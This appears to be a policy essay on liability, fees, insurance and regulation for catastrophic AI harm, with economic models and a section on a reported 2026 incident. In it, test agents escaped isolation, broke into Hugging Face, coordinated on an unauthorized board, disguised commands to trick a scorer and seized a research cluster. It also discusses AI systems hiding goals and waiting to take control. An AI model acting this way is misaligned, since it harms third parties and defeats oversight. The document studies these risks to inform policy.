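The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't be expected to prove negligence when the evidence is inside the companies. Under its model bill, a developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own. A developer that published its model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The institute's second model bill (2026) would apply ordinary product liability rules to AI models.

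The catastrophe bill differs sharply from the proposals of Hanson and Weil, who want to use smaller accidents to deter larger ones. Under the bill, an attack that did $900 million of property damage would not create strict liability if it met none of the other conditions. The clinical trial in Weil's example would not either, unless it killed 100 people or seriously injured 500. But the bill counts deaths together over twelve months, so a developer could become liable after many separate accidents.

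The bill also doesn't require insurance. Its findings describe harms too large for a victim or a company using the model to absorb or insure against, but the bill doesn't require the developer to show that it could pay for them. A developer could therefore still be unable to pay all the damages it owed, and victims would bear the rest of the loss unless another developer had contributed to the model and could pay. The bill would leave other liability claims and state regulators' existing powers in place.

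The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants to keep both public oversight and liability at the federal level too. It says private organizations that check AI models can never replace public authority, and that complying with federal safety rules should not by itself protect a developer from lawsuits. This would rule out the safe harbors that Ball and others have proposed.

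## Whether liability can deter a harm too large to pay for

Many advocates of licensing or a pause doubt that damages can deter a company that could never pay them. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is about to release a system with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. A safety measure that halves that chance would prevent an expected loss of $50 billion (0.05% of $100 trillion), so it is worth taking if it costs less than that.

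Under strict liability, the developer's owners can lose only the company, so the measure is worth 0.05% of $1 trillion, or $500 million, to them. If it costs $2 billion, they will reject it, although it is worth 25 times that to the world. This is the judgment-proof problem on a much larger scale. The company can pay only a hundredth of the harm, so its owners will spend at most a hundredth of what a precaution is worth to the world.

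Strict liability gives the owners even less reason to make the catastrophe smaller. Suppose another measure would leave the chance at 0.1% but cut the damage to $50 trillion. That measure would also be worth $50 billion to the world, but nothing to the owners, who would lose the company either way. Weil made this point in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* and concluded that direct liability doesn't work for uninsurable risks.

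Negligence does somewhat better. If a court would treat either measure as reasonable care, taking it removes the whole liability, which is worth 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. That is still only half the price of the measure. Courts can also demand a precaution that most of an industry neglects. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and found a breach of duty.

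### Giving the company more to lose

The table shows how much the first measure, which halves the chance of catastrophe, is worth to the people who decide whether to take it. The values in the insurance rows hold if the insurer charges by risk. Those in the near-miss rows hold if the developer owes Weil's punitive damages and the measure also halves the chance of a near miss.

| Situation | Value of the measure to them | Do they take it at $2 billion? |
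|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, company worth $1 trillion | $500 million | No |
| Negligence instead | $1 billion | No |
| Company worth $4 trillion | $2 billion | They break even |
| Ten executives also risk $1 billion each | $505 million | No |
| $10 billion of insurance | $505 million | No |
| $100 trillion of insurance | $50 billion | Yes |
| One near miss per catastrophe | $1 billion | No |
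| Ten near misses per catastrophe | $5.5 billion | Yes |
| 100 near misses per catastrophe | $50.5 billion | Yes |

A richer company takes more care, but slowly. At $4 trillion it would still reject a $5 billion measure worth ten times its price.

Personal liability adds little deterrence because even very rich executives own little compared with the harm. The threat of prison can also fail to deter them. If a chief executive would give up $100 million to avoid a long sentence, a $2 billion safety measure that cuts the chance of one by 0.05 percentage points is worth $50,000 to him. If he owns 1% of the company, his share of the cost is $20 million, so he rejects the measure. A manager without shares bears none of the cost and might be more careful, though the owners could replace him.

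Prison works much better as a penalty for skipping the measure. If inspectors catch half the executives who skip it, the same sentence costs the chief executive an expected $50 million, so he pays his $20 million share of the measure's cost instead. But that penalty enforces a safety rule, which applies whether or not anyone gets hurt.

Insurance for the full $100 trillion would solve the problem if anyone could sell it, because the measure would cut the premium from $100 billion to $50 billion. A real policy, covering around $10 billion, hardly changes the decision of a company that already has $1 trillion to lose.

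Charging for near misses is the most promising change in the table. The release creates an expected loss of $100 billion. If near misses are 100 times as common as catastrophes, the developer has a 10% chance of a near miss, and the award is $1 trillion, which it is just able to pay. If they are only ten times as common, the award should be $10 trillion, and the developer pays a tenth of it. That is still enough to make the $2 billion measure worthwhile, as it would be with only three near misses per catastrophe. Punitive damages can therefore improve a developer's decision even if it can't pay them in full.

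### The owners would die too

Human extinction would kill the developer's owners along with everyone else, so they have a reason to avoid it even if no court could punish them. When Filan suggested that the worst outcomes would be quite bad for the companies too, Weil replied that those outcomes were "orders of magnitude less bad for them than for the world".

In his example, a release has an expected profit of $50 billion. Suppose a thousand people own and run the company, and each values their own life at $1 billion, a hundred times the figure American agencies use. Their lives are then worth $1 trillion to them in total, so they cancel the release only if the risk of extinction is above 5%. If all eight billion lives are counted at $10 million each, the expected deaths outweigh the profit once the risk passes about 1 in 1.6 million. Between those two levels of risk, the owners would go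 ahead with a release that everyone else should want to stop.

Filan objected that many people put the chance of doom above 10%. Weil asked whether they meant from a single system, and Filan said perhaps they meant AI development in general. If 20 releases each carry a 0.5% risk, the total is nearly 10%, but no single release comes near the 5% at which these owners would stop. Self-preservation also gives the owners no reason to prevent a catastrophe they expect to survive, such as a pandemic they could wait out somewhere remote.

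When the risk is above 5%, the owners' interests are mostly the same as the world's. Owners who release such a system anyway probably don't believe the risk is that high, so a larger penalty may not change their minds.

### Bad incentives and overconfidence

Filan asked Weil how to tell whether the danger comes mostly from harm that falls on other people or from developers' irrationality. Liability is a remedy for harm to others, but it does much less when a developer misjudges the risk.

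Suppose a company could pay for the whole $100 trillion harm but believes the chance of catastrophe is 0.001%, when it is really 0.1%. It thinks a safety measure that halves the risk would prevent an expected loss of $500 million, and rejects it because it costs $2 billion. Underestimating the risk by a factor of 100 weakens the company's incentive as much as being able to pay only a hundredth of the harm. A company worth only $1 trillion that makes the same mistake values the measure at $5 million, a ten-thousandth of the $50 billion expected loss it would prevent.

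Near-miss damages may not deter a company that underestimates the risk of catastrophe, because it will probably underestimate the risk of near misses too. Paying for a near miss might correct its estimate, if the company survives and has time to learn.

Weil called this a fair criticism of liability without compulsory insurance. He gave the example of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who rejects the idea that AI could cause extinction. A more cautious insurer could overrule such a company, but only if the insurer had enough at stake. With a $10 billion policy, the measure would save the insurer just $5 million in expected claims, so it would not insist that the company spend $2 billion, however well it understood the danger.

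Filan then asked whether people disagree too much about AI risk for liability to work, since insurers might not know what to avoid and juries might not know what to award. Weil accepted that the damages he proposed would be hard to calculate, but said that detailed regulation requires even more knowledge, because a regulator also has to know which precautions would work. This is a good argument against telling developers how to build a safe system, but a weaker one against limiting the computing power used in training, since a government can set a limit without knowing how to make a more powerful system safe.

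Even with good incentives and careful developers, a system could look safe on all the available evidence and still kill everyone. Weil said it was too much to expect any policy short of a ban to prevent this.

### When a rival may cause the disaster anyway

Competition weakens the restraint that comes from the owners' fear of death. Suppose they believe a rival is 90% likely to release an equally dangerous system if they cancel their own release. Cancelling then removes only a tenth of the risk to their own lives. The thousand owners who would have stopped at a 5% risk of extinction now stop only at 50%. If several developers reason this way, each may accept a risk it would have refused without rivals.

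Competition also weakens the owners' fear of losing their company, because a $100 trillion catastrophe would probably ruin every AI developer, whoever caused it. Without a rival, cancelling the release spares the owners a 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion, which is worth $1 billion. If there is a 90% chance that a rival would take their place, cancelling removes only a tenth of that risk and is worth $100 million.

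Liability would correct this if developers could pay in full. A company would owe damages only for its own system, so cancelling the release would save it $100 billion in expected damages whatever its rival did. It could not justify the release financially by saying that someone else would have done it anyway. But if the catastrophe would bankrupt both companies, that justification would still hold, because the owners would lose everything whether or not their own company was liable.

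Even if companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would still be under pressure to be first, because waiting can cost a company more in lost business than it saves in damages. Trout calls the race for market share potentially "existential" for the companies themselves. A company that expects to fail if it comes second also has less to lose from a judgment that would bankrupt it.

Weil expects that strict enough liability in one country could push AI development to others, and suggests treaties under which courts enforce each other's judgments. Such treaties would make it harder to escape damages by moving abroad, but they would not provide the money to pay for a $100 trillion catastrophe.

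### Formal models

The most relevant economic model is in a preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. It has two periods and one developer, who charges users the full value they expect to get from an AI system. Each additional user adds to a harm of unknown size that falls on everybody. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or test it on a limited group. A larger test is more likely to reveal something about the harm. In the second period, the developer can release the system widely or withdraw it.

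If the developer agrees with society about the risk and can pay for all the harm, damages lead it to make the best choices about testing and release. The paper then relaxes each assumption.

A developer that is more optimistic than society expects to pay less in damages than society expects it to owe, so it releases systems that it should withdraw. If it believes there is no risk, damages never deter it. A tax set beforehand could fix this, but only if the regulator knew what each developer believed, because the tax would have to be higher for optimists. Every developer would then pretend to be a pessimist to get the lower tax.

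Now suppose that the developer has the same beliefs as society but can't pay more than its revenue. Let *H* be the harm and *R* the revenue, and let E mean the average over everything that might happen. The developer's expected payment is:

- E[min(*H*, *R*)] if it pays damages after the harm
- min(E[*H*], *R*) if it pays a tax beforehand, based on the harm expected.

When a harm is unlikely but huge, it matters a great deal whether the developer pays before or after it happens. Suppose a system brings in $50 billion and has a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe. If the developer pays afterwards, it has a 0.1% chance of losing the $50 billion, an expected cost of only $50 million, so it releases the system. A tax paid beforehand is based on the expected harm of $100 billion. That exceeds the revenue, so the tax takes the whole $50 billion and leaves no profit from a release.

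Guerreiro and colleagues found that this tax leads to the right release decisions in the second period, despite the limit on what the developer can pay. The limit matters only when the expected harm exceeds the revenue, and in those cases the release would do society more harm than good. This result depends on the developer collecting the full value of its product. If the public gained benefits that nobody paid for, the tax could stop a worthwhile release. The tax also fails in the first period, when the developer tests the system on too many people because it doesn't pay for all the harm the test may do.

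The best argument for the fee that Trout would charge before each training run is that a company could pay it. A company worth $1 trillion could never pay $100 trillion after a catastrophe, but it could pay a $100 billion fee beforehand. If the $2 billion measure cut that fee to $50 billion, the company would take the measure. A fee based only on computing power would not create this incentive, because the measure would not lower it. For extinction, at $10 million a life, the company could pay the full fee only if the risk were below 1 in 80,000, and at any higher risk the fee would in effect ban the training run.

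Mandatory testing followed by approval is the policy that works best in the model. The regulator limits how many people take part in the test and uses the results to permit or forbid a wider release. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes or how much the developer can pay.

But the model favors approval partly because of its assumptions. Outcomes are evaluated using society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, so a developer that disagrees with the regulator always counts as too optimistic. The model also assumes that a developer can withdraw a system after releasing it. In a foom scenario, the system might behave well during the test and resist withdrawal afterwards. If a release can't be reversed, the best policy in the model is to permit systems whose benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest, which the regulator has to judge correctly without learning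 from a trial release.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) were more favorable to liability in an earlier version, in which the developer chose how novel its system would be and a test revealed the harm perfectly. Approval alone still left developers with reason to design systems that were too risky. Liability alone worked if developers could pay in full. If they couldn't, mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best result without requiring approval for release, provided tests were cheap. In another version, the economists supported testing with approval but said it would not guarantee an efficient result. Their recommendation has changed with their assumptions, so the latest version is better evidence about when approval helps than about whether governments should always require it.

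*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a new technology that raises growth but might prove disastrous. Many industries could use it, and some might be unable to give it up after a disaster. Society becomes less worried as time passes without a disaster. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and that if it is, a disaster has about a 10% chance of arriving each year. After ten years without one, the chance that the technology is disastrous has fallen from 20% to about 8%.

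Gradual adoption is best in this model because it leaves fewer industries stuck with the technology if a disaster comes. If the possible damage is large, faster growth in the technology's abilities is eventually a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the damage grows with those abilities and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the much larger benefits still to come.

Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too fast, as judgment-proof developers would. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across industries. Disinformation, for instance, could badly damage a democracy while making money for social media platforms. In the model, taxes tailored to each industry can fix both problems, but a single tax generally can't. Acemoglu and Lensman find that temporary bans in the most dangerous industries can help if tailored taxes are impossible. Their model assumes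 that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many industries use the technology. If wider use would reveal problems sooner, there would be more reason to adopt it quickly.

Other recent models differ on this and on taxes, according to the review by Guerreiro and colleagues. Gans found in 2024 that if companies can reverse their decisions, the chance to learn from use can justify faster adoption. In 2025 he found that taxes set in advance can produce the best result, in a model that leaves out developers' private disagreements about risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) studied regulators who don't know how companies learn, and favored trials in which the limit on the number of users changes as evidence comes in.

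Liability can also reduce the money available for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model and other companies that build products on it. Making the provider liable gives all of them more reason to invest in safety, but it also cuts their profits, which leads them to invest less. Which effect is larger depends on how safety affects the cost of accidents. In one case, the provider passes the whole cost on through higher access fees, and neither safety investment nor profits change.

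### When liability is enough

Liability can reduce some of the risk of an unpayable catastrophe even without near misses or insurance. The owners of the developer worth $1 trillion value the measure at $500 million, so they would take it if it cost $100 million. They would neglect precautions worth less to society than 100 times their cost, so liability is most useful while many cheap precautions remain.

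Liability will lead a developer to take more expensive precautions only if it expects to pay for smaller accidents that the same precautions would prevent. It would have to expect at least three of these accidents per catastrophe to justify the $2 billion measure, and about 100 to value the measure as highly as the world does. The developer also has to recognize the danger, or need cover from an insurer that recognizes it and has enough money at stake. Guerreiro and colleagues add that courts must be able to measure the harm and trace it to a particular developer. They consider damages a good choice if courts can do this and if developers know much more than regulators but don't disagree with them much about the risk.

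If no accidents small enough for a company to pay for would come before the catastrophe, the government has to act beforehand to get more than the cheapest precautions. The same is true if developers dismiss the danger and no insurer would bear enough of the loss to correct them. A fee can work if officials can estimate the risk, reward precautions and set a charge the company can pay. If they can't, or if no company could pay for the risk even in advance, only a limit on what developers may build or release can keep them from taking the risk. Officials can impose such a limit without knowing how to make the system safe, but they have to decide that it is dangerous before it has hurt anyone.

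## Whether smaller accidents warn of the catastrophe

Hanson and Weil both want the damages for smaller accidents to make developers guard against a catastrophe. For this to work, a developer must expect a good chance of an accident whose damages it could pay, and the accident must happen before the catastrophe. The cheapest way to prevent the accident must also make the catastrophe less likely.

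Weil told Filan that near misses don't have to be very common, as long as each system is very likely to cause one before it causes something worse. In principle none has to happen at all, since a developer that expects to pay for a near miss may work hard enough to avoid it. Filan thought ten cases would be much better than one, because some victims never sue and juries' awards vary. Weil agreed, but admitted that this might sound callous about the people hurt.

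### Systems that wait

A system with the goal of taking control has a reason to behave well until it can succeed. A reader of Hanson's post on Overcoming Bias added that the wait would be short if abilities grow as fast as believers in foom expect, because the system's chance of success might go from 50% to 99.99% in very little time. The reader doubted foom, but thought that anyone who accepted it should expect few failed attempts.

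The number of failures depends on how likely success must be before a system makes an attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, there are on average (1 − *s*)/*s* failures for every success.

| Chance of success when systems try | Failed attempts per success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

In the earlier example, a $2 billion safety measure paid for itself for a developer worth $1 trillion only if there were at least about three near misses for every catastrophe. Three failures for every success is a 25% success rate. So even if every failed attempt did harm the developer could be made to pay for, the developer would take the measure only if it expected AI systems to make attempts when their chance of success was 25% or less.

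Weil gave Filan some reasons to expect early attempts. A system may care only about one task, like the one in his clinical trial example, and getting caught might not matter to it once it had its results. A more ambitious system may act while its chances are still poor because it expects its developers to retrain it and change its goals. And even if one system would never fail visibly, a slightly different one might, and a developer can't be sure which it has built. The point about retraining is plausible, but a system that can hide its goals well enough to keep them through retraining has less reason to act early.

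Weil conceded that he doesn't know how likely the various harms are, or whether some kinds of catastrophe have no smaller version. If some do not, liability would give developers too little reason to guard against them, and he would want other policies. He has also said he isn't sure any politically realistic policy would do much about such catastrophes.

### Preventing the accident but leaving the danger

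Developers may also learn to prevent the accidents that cost them money without making a catastrophe less likely, which Weil says worries him. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing an accident whose damages the developer could pay, and also carries a risk of uninsurable catastrophe with an expected harm of $100 million. Punitive damages of $1 billion for the accident would make the developer expect to pay that $100 million. The developer could buy a $5 million patch that cuts the chance of the accident to 2% but doesn't reduce the catastrophic risk. It could also spend $50 million on retraining that removes four-fifths of the catastrophic risk but leaves the accident just as likely.

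If the award stays at $1 billion, the patch saves the developer $80 million and retraining saves it nothing. Under Weil's formula, the award should rise to $5 billion when accidents become rarer, so that the developer still expects to pay $100 million. The patch then saves nothing in punitive damages, while retraining saves $80 million and is worth its cost. But this works only if courts base the award on the harm the developer could have expected beforehand, and Weil's explanation is unclear about that.

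The formula would still fail if a patch made accidents very rare. If the patch cut the chance of an accident to 0.1%, the award should be $100 billion, but a developer that can pay only $10 billion would expect to pay $10 million. The patch would save it $90 million. Retraining would lower the proper award to $20 billion, but the developer would gain nothing, because it still couldn't pay more than $10 billion.

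Weil's other safeguard is to limit punitive damages to accidents that share causes with the uninsurable risk. When a reader objected that developers might prevent only the accidents that serve as warnings, without reducing the risk of catastrophe, Weil answered that the formula must put heavy weight on this connection. If a cheap patch would have prevented the accident but done nothing about a catastrophe, the victim would get little or nothing beyond compensation. The developer would then have no special reason to make the patch, but it would also have none to retrain the system unless it expected other accidents that did share the catastrophe's causes.

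Hanson's formula has neither safeguard, since the award doesn't rise when accidents become rarer and his eight conditions all count equally.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented accident of the kind Hanson and Weil have in mind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around their isolation during internal tests of hacking ability, reached the internet and broke into the company's systems. The agents ran code on dozens of servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

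The agents also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the agents had used four accounts on other services too, two of them only to read what was there. Most of the outsiders' losses probably came from investigating the intrusion and replacing credentials. The agents harmed OpenAI as well, knocking out one of its internal services and later taking control of a research cluster.

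Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined records of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

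These agents committed a serious and traceable offence for a trivial prize instead of waiting for a chance to take over the world, and the harm was small enough for OpenAI to pay for. This supports Hanson's expectation that near misses will happen. But it is weaker evidence about systems that want lasting control, which would have more reason to wait.

The agents also showed some ability to hide what they did. In more than 7% of the records that METR and Redwood examined, an agent made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer rather than people, and the examples were easy to spot. Still, a better version of the same trick could mislead a human investigator. One of the investigators later wrote that there might not be another warning this clear before it was too late.

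OpenAI's first repairs removed a visible fault without removing its cause. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' heavy activity caused an internal service to fail. OpenAI closed a known security hole, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. By July 8 the agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems. The security staff who made the repairs didn't understand what the agents had been doing, so OpenAI wasn't trying to escape damages. But a developer that cared only about avoiding damages might stop at the same kind of repair.

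Another OpenAI finding shows that such a repair could be cheap. After the attack, the company built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT could make this behavior over 100 times rarer. This precaution is very useful, but it leaves the underlying model unchanged, and nobody knows whether it would restrain a system that was trying to take control.

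### Other incidents, and who paid

After the attack became public, Anthropic investigated and found three unrelated cases in which its AI had done the same thing, according to Fortune (2026), which called the problem industrywide. BusinessToday's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* lists Google among the companies that have reported similar unauthorized access. Several leading developers have therefore had such accidents, but all these cases came from tests of hacking ability, and ordinary use may produce fewer.

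Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and provide $100 million worth of computing power, which the Hugging Face community would use to build defenses. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a restricted cybersecurity program, but there seems to be no report that it agreed to provide the computing power.

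Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first reported lawsuit on September 29. It argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law. It wants a court to bar the agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to make OpenAI change its development practices, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

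LASST claims it was injured because it had to divert staff and money to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. Press accounts mention no claim for damages, and Hugging Face is not involved, so the people whose systems the agents entered might receive no money even if LASST wins. By early October no court had ruled. Nobody seems to have reported a lawsuit or payment over Anthropic's three cases.

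This is discouraging for Weil, whose scheme depends on what developers expect. If a rich company publicly admits that its agents broke into another firm's servers, and the victim asks for computing power instead of suing, other developers have little reason to fear damages. But Hugging Face was deciding under current law, under which it would have to prove negligence and would probably recover little more than its losses. It might have sued if the law had made the claim easier to win and worth more.

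### Hanson's conditions applied to the attack

The table illustrates how a court might apply Hanson's eight conditions to the harm done to Hugging Face. No court has made any of these findings.

| Condition | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improving | Not met | OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had not told them to improve themselves |
| Agentic | Met | The agents planned and carried out the attack without human direction |
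| Wide scope of tasks | Disputed | The models had a wide range of skills, but OpenAI says they were pursuing a narrow goal |
| Intentional deception | Disputed | Agents falsified some records to fool the scorer, but rarely seemed to want to deceive people |
| Negligent owner monitoring | Disputed | OpenAI missed early signs and did not run its usual monitors on these tests, but it may deny that this was negligent |
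| Values changing greatly | Disputed | Some agents abandoned their own tasks to help the group, which may have been a change of tactics rather than values |
| Fighting its owners for self-control | Disputed | The agents repeatedly escaped their isolation, but OpenAI does not describe them resisting shutdown |
| Stealing non-owner property | Met | The agents took credentials and private data |

The count is therefore between two and seven. Suppose Hugging Face lost $5 million (an invented figure) and lawmakers had set M at $10 million.

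| Conditions counted | Damages if F = 2 | Damages if F = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $60 million | $240 million |
| 3 | $120 million | $960 million |
| 4 | $240 million | $3.84 billion |
| 5 | $480 million | $15.4 billion |
| 6 | $960 million | $61.4 billion |
| 7 | $1.92 billion | $246 billion |

With F = 4, the highest award is 1,024 times the lowest. The victim's actual loss matters much less. If Hugging Face lost $1 million instead of $5 million, each award would fall by only about a quarter. OpenAI could easily pay the lowest award, $240 million, but the highest, $246 billion, is about 25 times the largest insurance policies that Weil knew of.

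Lawyers would also argue over timing, because Hanson counts only conditions that contributed to the harm. The agents' escape from isolation did contribute, but they did not take control of OpenAI's research cluster until July 19, after Hugging Face had announced the breach. A court should therefore ignore the takeover when it decides whether the agents fought their owners.

The monitoring condition could discourage companies from admitting mistakes. OpenAI published its finding that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. If a court counted a third condition because of that admission, the award would rise from $240 million to $960 million. OpenAI also gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their private reasoning. Its lawyers might have opposed both disclosures under Hanson's rule.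 Others can't learn from a near miss that the developer keeps secret, so the rule would probably need compulsory reporting or a discount for companies that report voluntarily.

### Why the companies changed course

After the attack, OpenAI paused some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It also required monitoring on many more tests and moved staff to safety work, at what it called significant cost. If fear of paying damages led to these changes, they are good evidence for liability. Otherwise, they show only that near misses can make companies more careful.

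OpenAI had announced stricter controls by July 21, ten weeks before LASST sued. The threat of liability could still have prompted them, since it is supposed to change behavior before anyone files a claim. But Hugging Face's losses seem to have been small, so OpenAI probably lost more by delaying its most advanced models than it could have expected to pay Hugging Face under current law. It may have feared the damages it would owe after a larger accident.

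Publicity may also have prompted the changes. By August, Fortune was calling the attack a public relations crisis that was costing OpenAI millions, and Delangue was openly wondering why any leading developer wouldn't constantly monitor its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the signs OpenAI had missed. OpenAI's own policies may have mattered too, since it promised to review the incident under its framework for dangerous capabilities. The company attributed the changes to the incident and to the abilities of Astra, its next model. It did not mention damages, but a company that expected a lawsuit would have good reason not to.

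OpenAI's behavior before the attack suggests that its internal policies weren't enough on their own. It made only local repairs in May and early July, when the public didn't know about the agents' misconduct and no victim had come forward, partly because the people who saw the warnings didn't make their importance clear to those in charge. The attack then exposed the company to bad publicity, possible damages and official scrutiny all at once, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered most.

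Anthropic's decision to search its records and publish three cases is slightly better evidence, because a company that mainly feared damages would have had reason not to look. Publicity and Anthropic's own policies therefore seem more likely explanations, though the company may also have expected the facts to come out anyway.

Better evidence could come from a change in the law that didn't follow an accident. If a state adopted strict liability and developers tightened their tests soon afterwards, with no new incident in the news, fear of damages would be the most likely reason. Researchers could also compare accidents that companies settled quietly with publicized accidents that gave no one grounds to sue, such as an escape that a developer stopped before it harmed anyone. If companies responded just as strongly to the publicized accidents, damages would seem less important. LASST's lawsuit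 might help if it forced OpenAI to produce budgets and internal messages showing who asked for the pause and why.

It would be just as useful to know whether the changes dealt with the causes of the attack. METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs encouraged the misconduct and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably fix the underlying problem. OpenAI's test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure could provide part of the answer. If accidents became rarer while models still failed that test without their usual safeguards, much of the danger would remain, with fewer accidents to warn of it.

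## Whether insurers will cover AI developers and make them safer

After an accident, a developer may fix only the visible problem and carry on, as OpenAI did in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face. An insurer that must pay for the next accident has a reason to check whether the cause is still there. Weil and Trout both rely on this incentive when they call for compulsory insurance. It works only if insurers sell developers policies large enough to matter and find it cheaper to prevent harm than to fight claims.

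### What developers can buy

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, it warned that no single insurer, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The National Law Review also quotes a warning that Anthropic might not find cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these filings, so the warnings prove little by themselves.

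Insurers give much the same account. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest AI companies could afford billions of dollars of cover and would buy it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which quotes him, also reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, though Semafor noted that sources disagreed about the figure and treated it as the upper end. OpenAI was considering using its investors' money instead of insurance, and Anthropic was already paying part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement itself.

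| Sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| Munich Re's limit for errors by AI models | $50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks | Up to $300 million |
| Level above which Trout expects the market to fail | $500 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Minimum cover in Trout's proposed mandate | $2 billion |
| Most that Trout thinks any company can insure | $20 billion |

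The insurance industry has enough money to sell much larger policies. Trout puts the spare capital of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, and airlines and nuclear operators already buy policies in the low billions. But that capital also backs every other policy those insurers have sold, and they can't yet judge how much they would risk by covering AI. They have few past losses to learn from. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re asks how insurers can assess a model like Anthropic's Mythos when outsiders can't examine it. According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of the nine tests that insurers use to decide whether they can cover a new risk. Nobody knows the largest possible loss or how often losses will occur, and insurers can't see how their clients use the technology.

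### The new exclusions

Insurers have also been gaining the right to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes the standard forms that most American commercial insurers use, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to the National Law Review, the broadest excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to product liability cover. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests.

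These numbers overstate how far insurers have retreated. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show that it has done so. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had no plans to apply the exclusions it had requested, and Bloomberg Law calls the rollout so far limited. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risks that insurance covers are still "silent", meaning that the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, reports Erin Kenneally's claim that insurers are now excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it. She may be right, but she has a commercial interest in the issue because her company sells underwriters the evidence they would need to start covering AI again.

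Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has tried to stop the trend of insurers excluding AI. The head of its brokerage business, Nick Studer, told leading insurers in a letter that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that led to more disputes, and that Marsh would advise clients to leave insurers that did it. Marsh negotiates for buyers, so its objection is unsurprising, but it can move a great deal of business to other insurers. Studer accepted that AI agents create some new kinds of exposure that the industry will have to learn to manage.

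The exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI, since the few that build frontier models need special cover anyway. But the exclusions could still increase what developers owe. For example, a hospital whose policy no longer covers AI errors has more reason to sue the developer, or to insist on a contract that makes the developer pay.

### When one model fails everywhere

Insurance is affordable because most policyholders don't have accidents in the same year, but companies that all rely on the same few AI models might.

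Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 10,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of claiming the full amount this year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million. If the claims are independent, the total will almost always stay below $130 million, so the insurer needs about $30 million in reserve beyond the expected claims. But if all 10,000 companies use the same AI model, and the only danger is a 1% chance that it fails for all of them at once, the insurer needs $10 billion to be sure of paying. It still pays $100 million on average. If investors want 5% a year for keeping the additional $9.9 billion available, that costs $495 million, and the price of each policy rises from about $10,000 to almost $60,000.

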